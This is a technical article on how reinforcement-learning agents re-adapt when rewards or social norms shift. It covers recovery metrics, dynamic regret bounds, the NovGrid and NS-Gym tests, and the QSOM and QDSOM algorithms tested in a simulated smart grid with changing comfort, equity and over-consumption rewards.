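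The agent would periodically update its model and redefine its utility function. Hibbard thought people would regard it as a "catastrophe" if AI systems ran the world by their old values, just as few people today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. An agent that maximises its present utility function may have no reason to replace it, so Hibbard made the replacement part of the agent's definition instead of an action it could choose. The set of people who count could also change, perhaps by a consensus of its current members.

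At each update, the agent judges all possible futures by the values people hold at that moment. Hibbard chose this so that the agent could not gain by making people easier to please. But the agent therefore follows changes in values without planning for them. If people accept gas today, the agent might commit a neighbourhood to a twenty-year gas contract, even if it predicts that they will object in five years. The proposal is also far from practical, since Hibbard says that no computer in this universe could calculate the equations exactly.

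### What a scripted change leaves out

In a simulation, an experimenter can replace one reward function with another at a fixed step, after which every action receives the correct new score. Real shifts in social mores can take much longer. Van de Poel cites an estimate by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change without extreme external events, though other studies have found faster change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that most people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another.

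A slow shift in values can cause a sudden change in the best action. In the divided neighbourhood, the best draw under the averaged reward stays at 2 kWh as the share of households that favour fairness grows from half to about 78%, then falls to 1 kWh. An experimenter who scripted only the final jump would miss the long period when the best draw stayed the same while the weights changed.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people and their AI assistants as social conditions change. The values best suited to those conditions drift a little at each step and occasionally jump. Some values apply to everyone and others only to particular groups. Neighbours and AI assistants both influence people's values. Each assistant estimates its user's values with a running average, M ← (1 − λ)M + λV, where M is the estimate and V is the user's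 current values. If the user's values drift at a steady rate, the estimate stays 1/λ steps behind, which is 20 steps when λ = 0.05.

On a real energy grid, people would also have to notice a shift in norms and agree on a new reward function before the agent could start to adapt. A test with a scripted change measures only how long the agent then takes to adapt. Noticing the shift and agreeing on a response may take much longer, especially if people hide their views. Van de Poel notes that private attitudes to sex in the Netherlands had already begun to change by around 1963, when the pill arrived, although the dominant public norm was still traditional.

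## What it means to re-adapt and how it is measured

An agent re-adapts when it learns a new policy that restores its performance to a stated level after a change in its environment or reward function. An agent with a frozen policy does not re-adapt, even if its actions vary with the weather. Nor does an agent whose policy keeps changing without increasing its reward.

The household with 180-day seasons, whose agent lags 20 days behind each switch, illustrates the parts of this process. At the start of winter, performance drops from 1.0 to 0.0. The recovery time, the number of steps until performance returns to the stated level, is 20 days. The final level is 0.8, and the total loss is 16 points. Retention can be seen only when summer returns. An agent that had kept its summer behaviour and recognised the season would avoid the 8-point loss at that switch.

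The stated level has to suit the new conditions. No policy can earn 1.0 in winter, so an agent that had to regain its summer reward would never count as recovered. Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), used 95% of an agent's own final level in one set of experiments. This avoids the problem, but an agent that settles at a poor level can reach 95% of it quickly, so recovery time means little without the final level.

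Retention needs its own test. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent's performance on a task just after learning it with its performance on the same task later, so a negative score means forgetting. In one experiment with simulated household robots, two systems learned to classify objects. The faster learner forgot more, with a retention score of −20.8 compared with −0.4 for the slower one. The paper also reports a failed attempt to devise a general measure of recovery after a drop in performance.

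An agent can also retain knowledge that is no longer true. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as agents that keep written notes about their surroundings, and changed those surroundings without warning. Where the relevant notes had been correct before the change, the agents had recorded 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the facts that were still true throughout, so their main difficulty was updating old knowledge rather than retaining it.

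### Equal averages, different recoveries

Average reward can hide all of this. Suppose one household's agent takes 45 days of winter to switch to the small draw. A second household has a frozen agent that makes the small draw on a random three days in four, all year round. Their rewards over the winter look like this:

| | Days 1–45 | Days 46–180 | Winter average | Recovery time (to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
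| Learning agent | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 45 days |
| Frozen agent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Never |

The learning agent and the frozen agent both average 0.6 over the winter, but only the learning agent adapts. If the winter lasted twice as long, the learning agent would average 0.7 and the frozen agent still 0.6. If it lasted only 45 days, the frozen agent would score far higher than the learning agent. An average over one period can't show how the agents would compare if changes came more or less often.

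The size of the initial drop is also a poor guide to how well an agent recovers. Huang and colleagues measured how much an agent's notes helped by subtracting its score without notes from its score with them. This advantage initially fell by 36.0 points when resources moved or changed names, and by 36.6 points when a job required different tools. By the fourth affected task, agents had regained almost all of their advantage after the resource changes, but were still 8.7 points short after the tool changes. The two kinds of change occurred in different environments, so the tasks may explain part of the difference in recovery.

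### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret combines the drop and the recovery into one number. In the version that Jali and colleagues use, it is

Dynamic regret = Σₜ (J*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t and J*ₜ is the best long-run average that any policy could earn if the conditions at step t lasted forever. Static regret instead compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. In the household example, the best fixed policy that ignores the season earns 252 points a year, and a policy that is always right earns 324. A learner with a 20-day lag earns 300. Its static regret is −48, which looks excellent, while its dynamic regret of 24 shows that it could still improve.

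Dynamic regret can also be too strict a measure. If the best action changes every day, finding today's best action doesn't help the agent tomorrow, yet its regret grows whenever it fails to choose that day's best. Jali and colleagues mention a criticism that dynamic regret therefore leads to too much exploration.

How much regret an agent can avoid depends on how much its world changes. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, divide a run into episodes of H steps and define the variation budget for rewards as

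Δᵣ = Σₘ Σₕ max |rₘ₊₁,ₕ(s, a) − rₘ,ₕ(s, a)|

For each step h, the formula takes the largest change in reward, across all states and actions, between episode m and the next episode. It then adds up these changes over the whole run. A second budget adds up changes in the transition probabilities in a similar way, and Δ is the sum of the two budgets.

Changes within an episode don't count toward the budget, so the length of an episode matters. The start of winter counts if each episode lasts a day, but seasons that recur on the same dates don't count if each episode lasts a year, because a given date, such as 10 January, always has the same rewards.

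The budget measures how much the world changes, not how much the agent has to relearn. On the grid with three possible draws, changing the weights of comfort and fairness from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8 uses 0.21 of the budget and makes a different draw the best. Adding 0.21 to the reward for every draw uses the same amount, but the agent has nothing to relearn. *CHIRPs* (2024) proposes instead estimating how much regret a change would cause. In two quite different environments, one such estimate, a distance between the old and new decision processes, tracked agents' performance.

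### Why faster change costs more

Mao and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. Their result covers tabular problems with S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and T steps in total. For any learning algorithm, there is a changing world in which its dynamic regret is at least of the order of

(S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × (H × T)^(2/3)

Dividing the total loss by the number of steps, T, gives the loss per step, which grows in proportion to the cube root of Δ/T, the average change per step. If the world changes eight times as fast, the unavoidable loss per step doubles.

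In a simplified version of the argument for the cube root, an opponent secretly picks one action to score 0.1 more than the others. Because rewards are noisy, the agent needs roughly 1/0.1² = 100 tries to find it. If the opponent picks again every 100 steps, the agent has hardly found the best action before it changes, and it loses up to about 0.1 per step. This uses 0.001 of the budget per step. With eight times as much budget, the opponent can make the difference 0.2, which takes about 25 tries to find, and pick again every 25 steps. This doubles the loss per step to about 0.2, and two is the cube root of eight. A cleverer agent can't avoid this loss, because there is too little evidence between changes.

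Upper bounds show how close known algorithms come to this limit. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) gives a method for converting certain algorithms for stationary worlds into algorithms for changing ones. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source | Dynamic regret is at most of the order of | Must the agent know Δ? |
|---|---|---|
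| Mao and colleagues, first algorithm | (S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, second algorithm | The same, plus (H × T)^(3/4) | No |
| Wei and Luo | (S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × H^(5/3) × T^(2/3) | No |
| Jali and colleagues | (S × A)^(1/2) × Δ^(1/6) × T^(5/6) | No |

The first three bounds apply to worlds divided into episodes, and the two from Mao and colleagues hold with high probability once the run is long enough. The bound for their first algorithm exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of H^(1/3), which is about 2.9 for a 24-step episode. Jali and colleagues' bound applies to a single run without episodes and is much weaker when change is slow. If the average change is one millionth per step, the sixth root in their bound is 0.1, while a cube root would be 0.01.

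If changes are large but rare, a guarantee based on their number is better than one based on their total size. Wei and Luo's method can also achieve regret on the order of √(L × T), where L is the number of changes. For one change of size 1 in a million steps, that is about 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), again ignoring the other factors.

All these bounds describe the worst case. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the dynamic regret of Mao and colleagues' first algorithm by 74% in one test environment and 91% in another, mainly by having it discard less of what it had learned. The worst case that Mao and colleagues constructed for their proof also differs from seasonal change, because nothing the agent learned before a change helps afterwards, whereas an agent that remembers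 last winter can use what it learned when winter returns.

### Recovery in NovGrid

Researchers usually measure recovery in small simulated worlds where they control the change. *NovGrid* (2022) introduced one in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal, past obstacles such as locked doors and lava. The rules change without warning at an episode the experimenter chooses. Balloch's dissertation describes 11 ready-made changes. Some make the shortest solution longer, some shorter, and others require a different solution of the same length.

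Balloch compared three agents. PPO, a standard algorithm, learns only from real experience. DreamerV2 learns a model of its world and trains its policy on imagined experience. WorldCloner, Balloch's own design, uses both real experience and imagined experience from a model made of explicit rules. The table gives the number of steps each agent took to recover, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
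|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |

After the change of key, all three agents ended within 0.003 of one another, so comparing only their final performance would have missed a fourfold difference in recovery time. The ranking also depends on whether we count environment steps or policy updates. DreamerV2 needed the fewest environment steps but about 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. In a household where every mistake means a cold evening, environment steps matter more than computation.

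In another experiment, Balloch compared exploration methods using a score that averages the final reward before the change with the mean reward after it. On the change of key, an agent with random noise in its neural network scored 0.813 and took about 970,000 steps to recover, while one that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations scored 0.809 and took 1,230,000. The results varied enough between runs that this ranking is uncertain, but the nearly equal scores are a poor guide to recovery time. The recovery times also exclude runs that never recovered, so an agent that usually fails could still appear fast. Interpreting them therefore requires the share of successful runs, which Balloch lists separately.

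### Controls for a fair test

An agent's reward can rise after a change even if the agent has learned nothing, because the weather may have improved or the old policy may already have suited the new conditions. The simplest check is to freeze a copy of the agent at the moment of change and run it under the same new conditions. The difference in reward between the learning agent and the frozen copy is what continued learning adds. On a shared grid, a frozen agent's reward can rise because its neighbours adapt, so an experimenter should also run a test with every agent frozen.

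Another copy of the agent should start from scratch after the change, with the same amount of new experience. If it learns as quickly as the experienced agent recovers, the old learning didn't help, and if it learns faster, the old learning slowed the experienced agent down. Baker and colleagues make a similar comparison with an agent that learns only one task. Old experience helped a great deal in Huang and colleagues' tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77.5 with its notes and 25.9 when the researchers cleared them after every task.

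Comparing how long an agent takes to recover with and without a warning separates slow detection from slow relearning. If the household agent recovers in 20 days without a warning and in 12 days with one, about 8 days of the delay came from not knowing about the change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this control into a toolkit that adds changes to standard test environments. An experimenter chooses what changes, when and by how much, and the schedule can be periodic or random. The agent may receive no notice, a signal that something has changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of its world.

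In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart while the pole's mass kept changing. An algorithm that plans by searching ahead scored 703 when notified of the changes and 149 when not. A deep Q-learning agent gained almost nothing from notification, scoring 101 with it and 96 without. AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained neural network, did worse with notification, scoring 204 compared with 251. All the algorithms trained and planned in stationary versions of the environment, so these scores reflect how well each could use new information, not how fast it could relearn.

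Finally, the change has to make the old policy clearly bad. Making lava harmless in NovGrid fails this condition, because the old route around the lava scored 0.972 and the new shortcut 0.991. An agent that never noticed the change would still score above 95% of the new maximum. In Balloch's comparison of exploration methods, six of the 11 algorithms "recovered" from this change in exactly 20,500 steps in every run that counted, probably because their performance was first measured at that point. A frozen copy of the agent would also pass this test, which would reveal the problem.

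Changes that don't lower an agent's reward are still worth testing separately, because norms can relax as well as tighten. If a neighbourhood lifts a ban on large draws, an agent that keeps making small ones earns as much as before, so no drop in reward prompts it to explore. DreamerV2 failed in this way when it kept avoiding lava that had become safe.

Neither set of tests measures much about how agents adapt to shifts in ethical norms, because Balloch kept the reward for reaching the goal the same throughout, and Keplinger and colleagues' benchmark changed only how the world responds to actions. Measuring that adaptation requires a test that changes an action's score partway through while keeping its consequences the same.

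## Two algorithms that never stop learning, QSOM and QDSOM

Chaput and colleagues designed QSOM and QDSOM for agents whose rewards may change at any point while the agents are in use. Both algorithms extend Q-learning to situations and actions represented by continuous numbers. They keep the agent's learning rates and exploration constant, whereas most training methods reduce them over time.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 on each of its first 1,000 tries and then, after social norms shift, 0 on each of the next 1,000. An agent that averages all its past rewards still values the action at 0.5, and would need 9,000 zeros in total to bring that estimate down to 0.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, each zero reduces the estimate by a tenth, so after n zeros it is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.1 at n = 22.

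A constant learning rate also keeps the estimate permanently noisy. When rewards vary independently around a fixed mean, the estimate's fluctuations stay √(α / (2 − α)) times as large as those of the rewards, which is 23% for a learning rate α of 0.1. The tuned version of QSOM uses α = 0.6 for its Q-table. At that rate, the estimate in the example above would fall below 0.1 after only three zeros, but its fluctuations would be 65% as large as those of the rewards, because the latest two rewards make up 84% of the estimate.

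### Self-organising maps

In the energy grid that Chaput and colleagues simulated, each agent receives 11 numbers, including the hour, the energy available and the charge in its own battery. It responds with six numbers, such as how much energy to draw from the grid and how much to sell. Even if each number could only be high or low, a plain Q-table would have 131,072 entries.

A self-organising map is a grid of units that learns to represent continuous data by a small set of typical points. Each unit has a prototype, which is a point in the same space as the data. When a new data point D arrives, the algorithm finds the best matching unit u, the one whose prototype is closest to D. It then moves the prototype W of every unit v towards D:

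W_v ← W_v + α × θ(u, v) × (D − W_v)

The neighbourhood function θ is 1 for the best matching unit and falls towards zero for units farther away on the grid. With α = 0.5, the best matching unit moves halfway to D, and a unit with θ = 0.2 moves a tenth of the way. Over many data points, the prototypes spread over the regions where data are common, and neighbouring units come to represent similar data.

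In the usual version, both α and the width of the neighbourhood shrink over time so that the map settles. *Learning behaviours*, the chapter of Chaput's thesis that presents the two algorithms, notes that the updates eventually become negligible, even after an abrupt change in the data. QSOM therefore keeps both values constant. This is a small change to the code. In ethicsai's *Source code for algorithms.qsom.som*, part of the published program, the function that would normally shrink the two values returns them unchanged, "to allow for long-term adaptation". A disabled line below it would have halved them every 1,000 steps, leaving less than 0.1% of their starting values after 10,000 steps.

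### One decision in QSOM

QSOM joins two such maps to a Q-table. The state map has one unit per table row, and the action map has one per column. The tuned version has 12 × 12 state units and 3 × 3 action units, so its table has 1,296 entries.

In a simplified example, a household agent observes only the temperature and its battery charge, and chooses only how much energy to draw, up to 4 kWh. The program scales every number to the range from 0 to 1, because an observation with a wider range would otherwise dominate the distances. On a cold evening the observation is (0.20, 0.50). The nearest state unit has the prototype (0.24, 0.46), and the agent treats that unit as its current state. The example has only three action units, and the row for this state contains 4.8 for drawing 1 kWh, 5.0 for 2 kWh and 4.0 for 3.2 kWh.

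The agent doesn't simply take the action with the highest entry. It chooses at random, with probabilities from the Boltzmann distribution:

P(j) = exp(Q(s, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(Q(s, k) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how much the agent explores. At the tuned value of 0.4, the agent chooses 2 kWh 59% of the time, 1 kWh 36% and 3.2 kWh 5%. At a lower temperature, the agent would choose 2 kWh more often.

The paper and the thesis chapter both print this formula with exp(Q(s, j)) / τ instead of exp(Q(s, j) / τ). In that form τ cancels out, and the probabilities would be 46%, 37% and 17% at any temperature. ethicsai's *Source code for algorithms.util.action_selector* divides by τ before taking the exponential, so the error is only in the printed formula.

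Suppose the agent chooses the 2 kWh unit, whose prototype is 0.50. It adds Gaussian noise, here +0.05, and draws 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 kWh. The noise is usually small, so the agent mainly tries draws close to the prototype, but an occasional large jump can lead the agent to a better draw farther away. The tuned noise setting is 0.06. Chaput and colleagues call this a variance, which would make the typical noise about 0.24, a quarter of the full range. If it is a standard deviation instead, the typical noise is only 0.06.

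### One learning step in QSOM

The agent now receives a reward of 2 and moves to a night state whose highest entry is 6.0, the same numbers as in the earlier Q-learning example. With γ = 0.9, the target is again 7.4. The agent first checks whether the noisy action did better than expected:

r + γ × max Q(s′, j′) > Q(s, j)

Since the target of 7.4 is more than 5.0, drawing 2.2 kWh counts as an improvement on 2 kWh, and the agent moves the action map towards it. With a learning rate of 0.2, the chosen prototype goes from 0.50 to 0.51, a draw of 2.04 kWh. If the target had been below 5.0, the agent would not have changed the action map.

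This test is crude, because the target may exceed the old entry only because the grid had energy to spare that evening, and not because of the extra 0.2 kWh. Even when the prototype is already the best draw, luck will sometimes push the target above the entry, and the prototype then moves to a worse action. If a shift in norms lowers every reward, few noisy actions, even those that suit the new norms well, can pass the test until the old entries have come down.

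Next, the agent updates the table. QSOM extends an algorithm that Andrew Smith developed at the University of Edinburgh, and it takes over a shortcut of Smith's. Units that are close together on a map represent similar states or actions, so the agent updates their entries too, but by less:

Q(i, k) ← Q(i, k) + α × ψ_U(i) × ψ_W(k) × [target − Q(i, k)]

The weights ψ_U and ψ_W come from the neighbourhoods on the state map and the action map, respectively. Both are 1 for the chosen state and action, so with α = 0.6 the chosen entry rises from 5.0 to 6.44. Another entry that starts at 5.0, but whose weights multiply to 0.1, rises to 5.14. According to ethicsai's *algorithms.qsom.qsom_agent.QsomAgent*, the published program updates all entries by default.

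The rule above is line 22 of the paper's Algorithm 2, written out for every entry. The paper's equation 8 is different, because it applies the weights only to the target:

Q(i, k) ← α × ψ_U(i) × ψ_W(k) × target + (1 − α) × Q(i, k)

The two rules agree for the chosen entry, but for a distant entry with weights near zero, equation 8 would keep only 40% of the value at each step, even though the agent has learned nothing about that state or action. An entry of 5.0 would fall to 0.05 after five steps. The thesis chapter prints the same equation, but a 2007 University of Edinburgh lecture on Smith's method, *Combining Kohonen Nets and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule that matches line 22, so equation 8 is very probably a misprint.

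Finally, the agent moves the state map towards the observation it acted on. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prototype of the best matching unit goes from (0.24, 0.46) to (0.22, 0.48), and its neighbours follow to a lesser degree.

### The dynamic map in QDSOM

QDSOM follows the same steps but uses dynamic self-organising maps, which Rougier and Boniface introduced in *Dynamic Self-Organising Map* (2011). Their update rule has no decaying schedule at all. How far a prototype moves depends on how well the map already represents the new data point:

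W_i ← W_i + α × ‖D − W_i‖ × h(i, u) × (D − W_i)

h(i, u) = exp(−‖P(i) − P(u)‖² / (η² × ‖D − W_u‖²))

Here ‖D − W_i‖ is the distance between the data point and the prototype of unit i, and P(i) is that unit's position on the grid. The elasticity η is a constant that sets how strongly moving one unit also moves the others.

With the tuned values α = 0.8 and η = 1, a best matching unit at a distance of 0.1 from the data point moves 8% of the way towards it, and its neighbours hardly move. The unit moves 40% of the way at a distance of 0.5 and 80% at a distance of 1.0, where h for an adjacent unit is 0.37, so the neighbours move noticeably too. The map therefore changes little while observations are familiar and reorganises when they are not, however many steps have passed.

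The printed formulas need correcting here too. The paper's update equation leaves out the old prototype, so a unit at 0.50 that should move slightly towards 0.60 would land at 0.008. Algorithm 2 includes the old prototype, but its neighbourhood function uses each unit's own distance from the data instead of the best matching unit's distance, and leaves out the squares. If the best matching unit is 0.1 from the data and its neighbour is 1.0 away, h is practically zero in the version above but 0.37 in Algorithm 2. The neighbour would then keep moving even when the map already represents the data well, which the dynamic map was meant to prevent.

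Calba, Dutech and Fix (2021), in *Density Independent Self-organized Support for Q-Value Function Interpolation in Reinforcement Learning*, also use the best matching unit's distance. They compared the two kinds of map on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. An ordinary map puts many units on the valley floor, where the car spends most of its time early on, and few on the rarer states that determine whether it gets out. Agents with either map reached a near-optimal policy of about 130 steps, but those with the dynamic map seemed to learn faster. On a second problem, the ordinary map had a slight advantage. The comparison provides little evidence about adaptation, because the problems did not change and the ordinary map's learning rate decayed.

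Better coverage of rare states could help an energy grid on unusually cold nights. But a dynamic map responds to unfamiliar observations, and a shift in ethical norms may leave the observations unchanged. The agent then has to adapt through its Q-table and action map rather than its state map. In Chaput and colleagues' own tests, QDSOM generally scored lower than QSOM.

The table shows the settings that Chaput chose for each algorithm.

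| Setting | QSOM | QDSOM |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the state map | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate of the action map | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Learning rate of the Q-table | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Action noise | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Temperature | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of both maps | – | 1 |

Chaput selected these values in a simulation whose reward function changed twice, which probably favoured high learning rates. Lower rates might do better in a world that changes less often. Elasticity can also matter. *A Bayesian Variational Principle for Dynamic Self Organizing Maps* (2022) proposes a variant that was less sensitive to it in experiments with high-dimensional data.

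### What changed from Smith's algorithm

The abstract of Smith's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Generalisation of Continuous Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2002), already describes the model as reliable in non-stationary, unpredictable and noisy environments. The Edinburgh lecture explains the method with a simulated robot that has six sensors and two motors and learns to avoid obstacles. Chaput and colleagues list the differences in the first six rows below, and the last two rows come from comparing their algorithm with the lecture.

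| | Smith's algorithm | QSOM and QDSOM |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates and exploration | Shrink over time | Constant |
| Choice of action | ε-greedy | Boltzmann |
| Noise added to actions | Uniform | Gaussian |
| Neighbourhood function | Linear | Gaussian |
| Type of map | Self-organising | Self-organising in QSOM, dynamic in QDSOM |
| Numbers in each action | 2 | 6 |
| Data for the state map | Random picks from the last 100 inputs | The latest observation |
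| Target for the Q-table | Rewards over a fixed number of steps | One reward plus the best entry for the next state |

The constant settings matter most for adaptation. In the lecture's version of Smith's algorithm, the learning rate of the Q-table falls from 1 to 0, so the agent can adapt to an early change, but its Q-table stops changing once the rate reaches 0. The lecture also reports that reducing exploration quickly improved the robot's performance sooner, while reducing it slowly gave better results in the long run. A designer who schedules these reductions therefore has to predict how long learning will take, which is impossible if mores may shift again at any time.

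Dropping the store of 100 inputs may have made learning worse. According to the lecture, a self-organising map learns better when successive inputs are not correlated, and picking inputs at random from a store helps to achieve this. On an energy grid, successive inputs are likely to be correlated, because one cold hour usually follows another.

### The costs of constant learning

An agent with a constant temperature explores forever. Suppose the best of nine actions has an entry 1.0 higher than the other eight. At a temperature of 0.4, the agent chooses it only 60% of the time. If the lead is 0.2, the share falls to 17%, not much better than the 11% of a random choice. The rest of the time, the agent takes actions it has already learned are worse, which may include unfair ones.

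The amount of exploration also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a new reward function halves every reward, the best policy stays the same, but the gaps between the entries eventually halve too. The agent in the first example would then choose the best action 30% of the time instead of 60%. A designer who rewrites the reward function may therefore also have to adjust the temperature.

Nine action units are also very few for six numbers. Combining just the highest and lowest value of each number would give 64 actions. The noise fills some of the gaps, and the units can move to where they are most useful, but all 144 states share the same nine prototypes. If the agent learns to draw slightly more on cold evenings, it will also draw slightly more on mild mornings when it uses the same unit.

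The neighbourhood links the nine units even more closely. With the published program's default neighbourhood size of 1, θ is 0.85 for an adjacent unit and still 0.28 for the opposite corner of the action map. In the worked example, an adjacent unit that stands for 3.2 kWh would move to about 3.03 kWh, four times as far as the chosen unit, because it starts much further from the successful draw. A single successful draw thus pulls all the other actions towards it, and the agent may lose options it needs in other situations or after the next change.

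The agent has no separate memory of earlier conditions. With a learning rate of 0.6, only 6% of an old estimate is left after three visits to the same state and action. This makes the agent quick to adapt to new norms, but if the old norms return, it has to learn them again.

Seasons are a partial exception. If winter observations look different from summer ones, they match different state units, and the summer rows of the table can survive the winter. But the state map also keeps moving. With the same default neighbourhood and a learning rate of 0.5, a unit five places away from the best matching unit moves nearly 1% of the way towards the current observation at each update. After 300 updates from similar winter hours, it would have moved about 94% of the way. Its row would still hold values learned in summer, but they would now apply to winter observations.

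Other researchers have used self-organising maps to preserve knowledge. In *Self-Organizing Maps as a Storage and Transfer Mechanism in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each unit of the map stores what an agent learned about an earlier task, and the agent uses the closest match to guide its exploration of a new one. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps* (2019) combines dynamic maps with neural networks to stop new learning from damaging what the networks have already learned.

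Neither QSOM nor QDSOM has a proof that it converges to a good policy. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) offers such a guarantee for continuous states and actions, but its method divides them into fixed cells before running Q-learning. In QSOM the cells shift whenever a prototype moves, so the same row of the table can stand for different situations at different times. Even if the cells were fixed, the constant learning rates would prevent the entries from settling, and the other households on the grid are learning at the same time. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the algorithms work well.

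## Tests in a simulated energy grid with seasons and changing rewards

Chaput and colleagues tested QSOM and QDSOM in a simulated smart grid, a small electricity network whose users both consume and supply energy. In some runs the energy needs followed the seasons, and in some the reward function changed once or twice. QSOM usually scored higher than the two standard algorithms they compared it with. But the scores are averages over whole runs, and a policy that never changed could also have scored well, so the results are weak evidence that the agents re-adapted.

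### The simulated neighbourhood

Each agent manages one building, and each step is one hour. A local hydropower plant supplies the neighbourhood, and every building has solar panels and a battery. The neighbourhood can also buy from the national grid, which supplies more polluting energy. Chaput took the buildings' energy needs from a public dataset's figures for Anchorage.

| Building | Number in small grid | Number in medium grid | Most energy per action (Wh) | Battery capacity (Wh) |
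|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 20 | 80 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Office | 5 | 19 | 14,100 | 2,500 |
| School | 1 | 1 | 205,000 | 10,000 |

The buildings in the small grid differ greatly in how much energy they can consume. If all of them consumed their maximum, the school would account for 63% of the total and each household for less than 1%.

Every hour, an agent chooses six amounts of energy:

- how much to consume from the local grid
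- how much to store from the local grid
- how much to consume from its battery
- how much to give from its battery to the local grid
- how much to buy from the national grid
- how much to sell to the national grid

Each agent bases its choices on 11 observations. Three are private: its battery charge, its comfort in the previous hour, and its balance from buying and selling. All agents share the other eight, which include the hour, the energy available and how equal comfort is across the neighbourhood.

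The needs come in two versions. The daily version averages them over the year, so every day has the same 24 values and there are no seasons. The annual version has a separate value for every hour of the year, with higher needs in winter.

The agents' observations do not include the date. In the open-source version of the simulator, ethicsai's *smartgrid.observation.global_observation.GlobalObservation* defines the hour as (t mod 24) / 24, so 8 a.m. looks the same in January and July. The season is therefore a hidden context, but the agents may be able to infer it from the energy supply. The simulator's default scenario provides a random amount between 80% and 120% of the buildings' total need each hour, according to ethicsai's *smartgrid.make_env.make_basic_smartgrid*. Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas (2023), in *Ethical Smart Grid*, describe the open-source version as a port "as close as possible"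 to the earlier one.

Suppose the total need at 8 a.m. is 300 kWh in January and 100 kWh in July. The supply is then between 240 and 360 kWh in January and between 80 and 120 kWh in July, so an agent can tell the season from a single observation and could learn one policy that works all year. Energy is no scarcer in winter than in summer, because supply rises with need.

Neither the paper nor the thesis chapter states how long the runs lasted. The open-source version runs for 10,000 steps by default, or about 417 days. If the original runs were this long, they covered one full year and the first 52 days of the next, which is too short to show whether the agents retained what they had learned in earlier seasons.

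### Three rewards and two scripted changes

The comfort reward is the agent's own comfort, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how well its consumption meets the building's need.

The equity reward measures how equal the buildings' comforts are. Equity is 1 minus the Hoover index, a measure originally used for income inequality:

H = Σ|cᵢ − c̄| / (2 × Σcᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the comfort of building i and c̄ is the average. Each agent's reward is the equity of the whole neighbourhood minus the equity calculated without that agent's building. If three households have comforts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, equity is about 0.92. Without the third household it would be 1, so that household's agent receives −0.08, while each of the others receives +0.02.

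ethicsai's *The SmartGrid use-case* explains that the national grid automatically covers any shortage and has an unlimited supply. One household's heavy use therefore doesn't reduce another's comfort, so equity is easier to achieve than on a grid with a limited supply. It also means that the third household's neighbours can't have taken its energy, which would have made penalising it unfair.

The over-consumption reward is meant to discourage agents from taking more than the local grid has. Let xᵢ be the energy that agent i consumes or stores from the local grid, X the total for all agents, and OC the amount by which they exceed the supply. The paper gives the formula

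R_oc = 1 − OC / X − (OC − xᵢ) / (X − xᵢ)

ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.over_consumption* divides the last term by X instead of X − xᵢ. Both are supposed to be difference rewards, but neither is. A difference reward would subtract the score the neighbourhood would have had without the agent, which is 1 minus the share it would have over-consumed. Both formulas subtract the share itself. The table shows the effect when the grid has 10 kWh and the neighbours take 6 kWh.

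| Agent takes | Paper's formula | Open-source code | True difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kWh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 kWh | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 4 kWh | 1.67 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| 6 kWh | 1.50 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

A true difference reward would only discourage over-consumption. The published versions also encourage the agent to use up any spare energy, which tends to increase its comfort. An agent trained only on this reward may therefore do fairly well on comfort even before comfort is added to its reward.

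The reward also has a loophole because it counts only energy from the local grid. An agent can buy polluting energy from the national grid and consume it from its battery without a penalty, although the small batteries limit how much it can gain. None of the tested rewards penalises overspending, even though affordability is one of the simulator's four moral values.

The scripted changes combine the three rewards as follows.

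| Steps | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,999 | R_oc | R_oc |
| 2,000–5,999 | (R_oc + R_eq) / 2 | (R_oc + R_eq) / 2 |
| 6,000 onwards | (R_oc + R_eq) / 2 | (R_oc + R_eq + R_comfort) / 3 |

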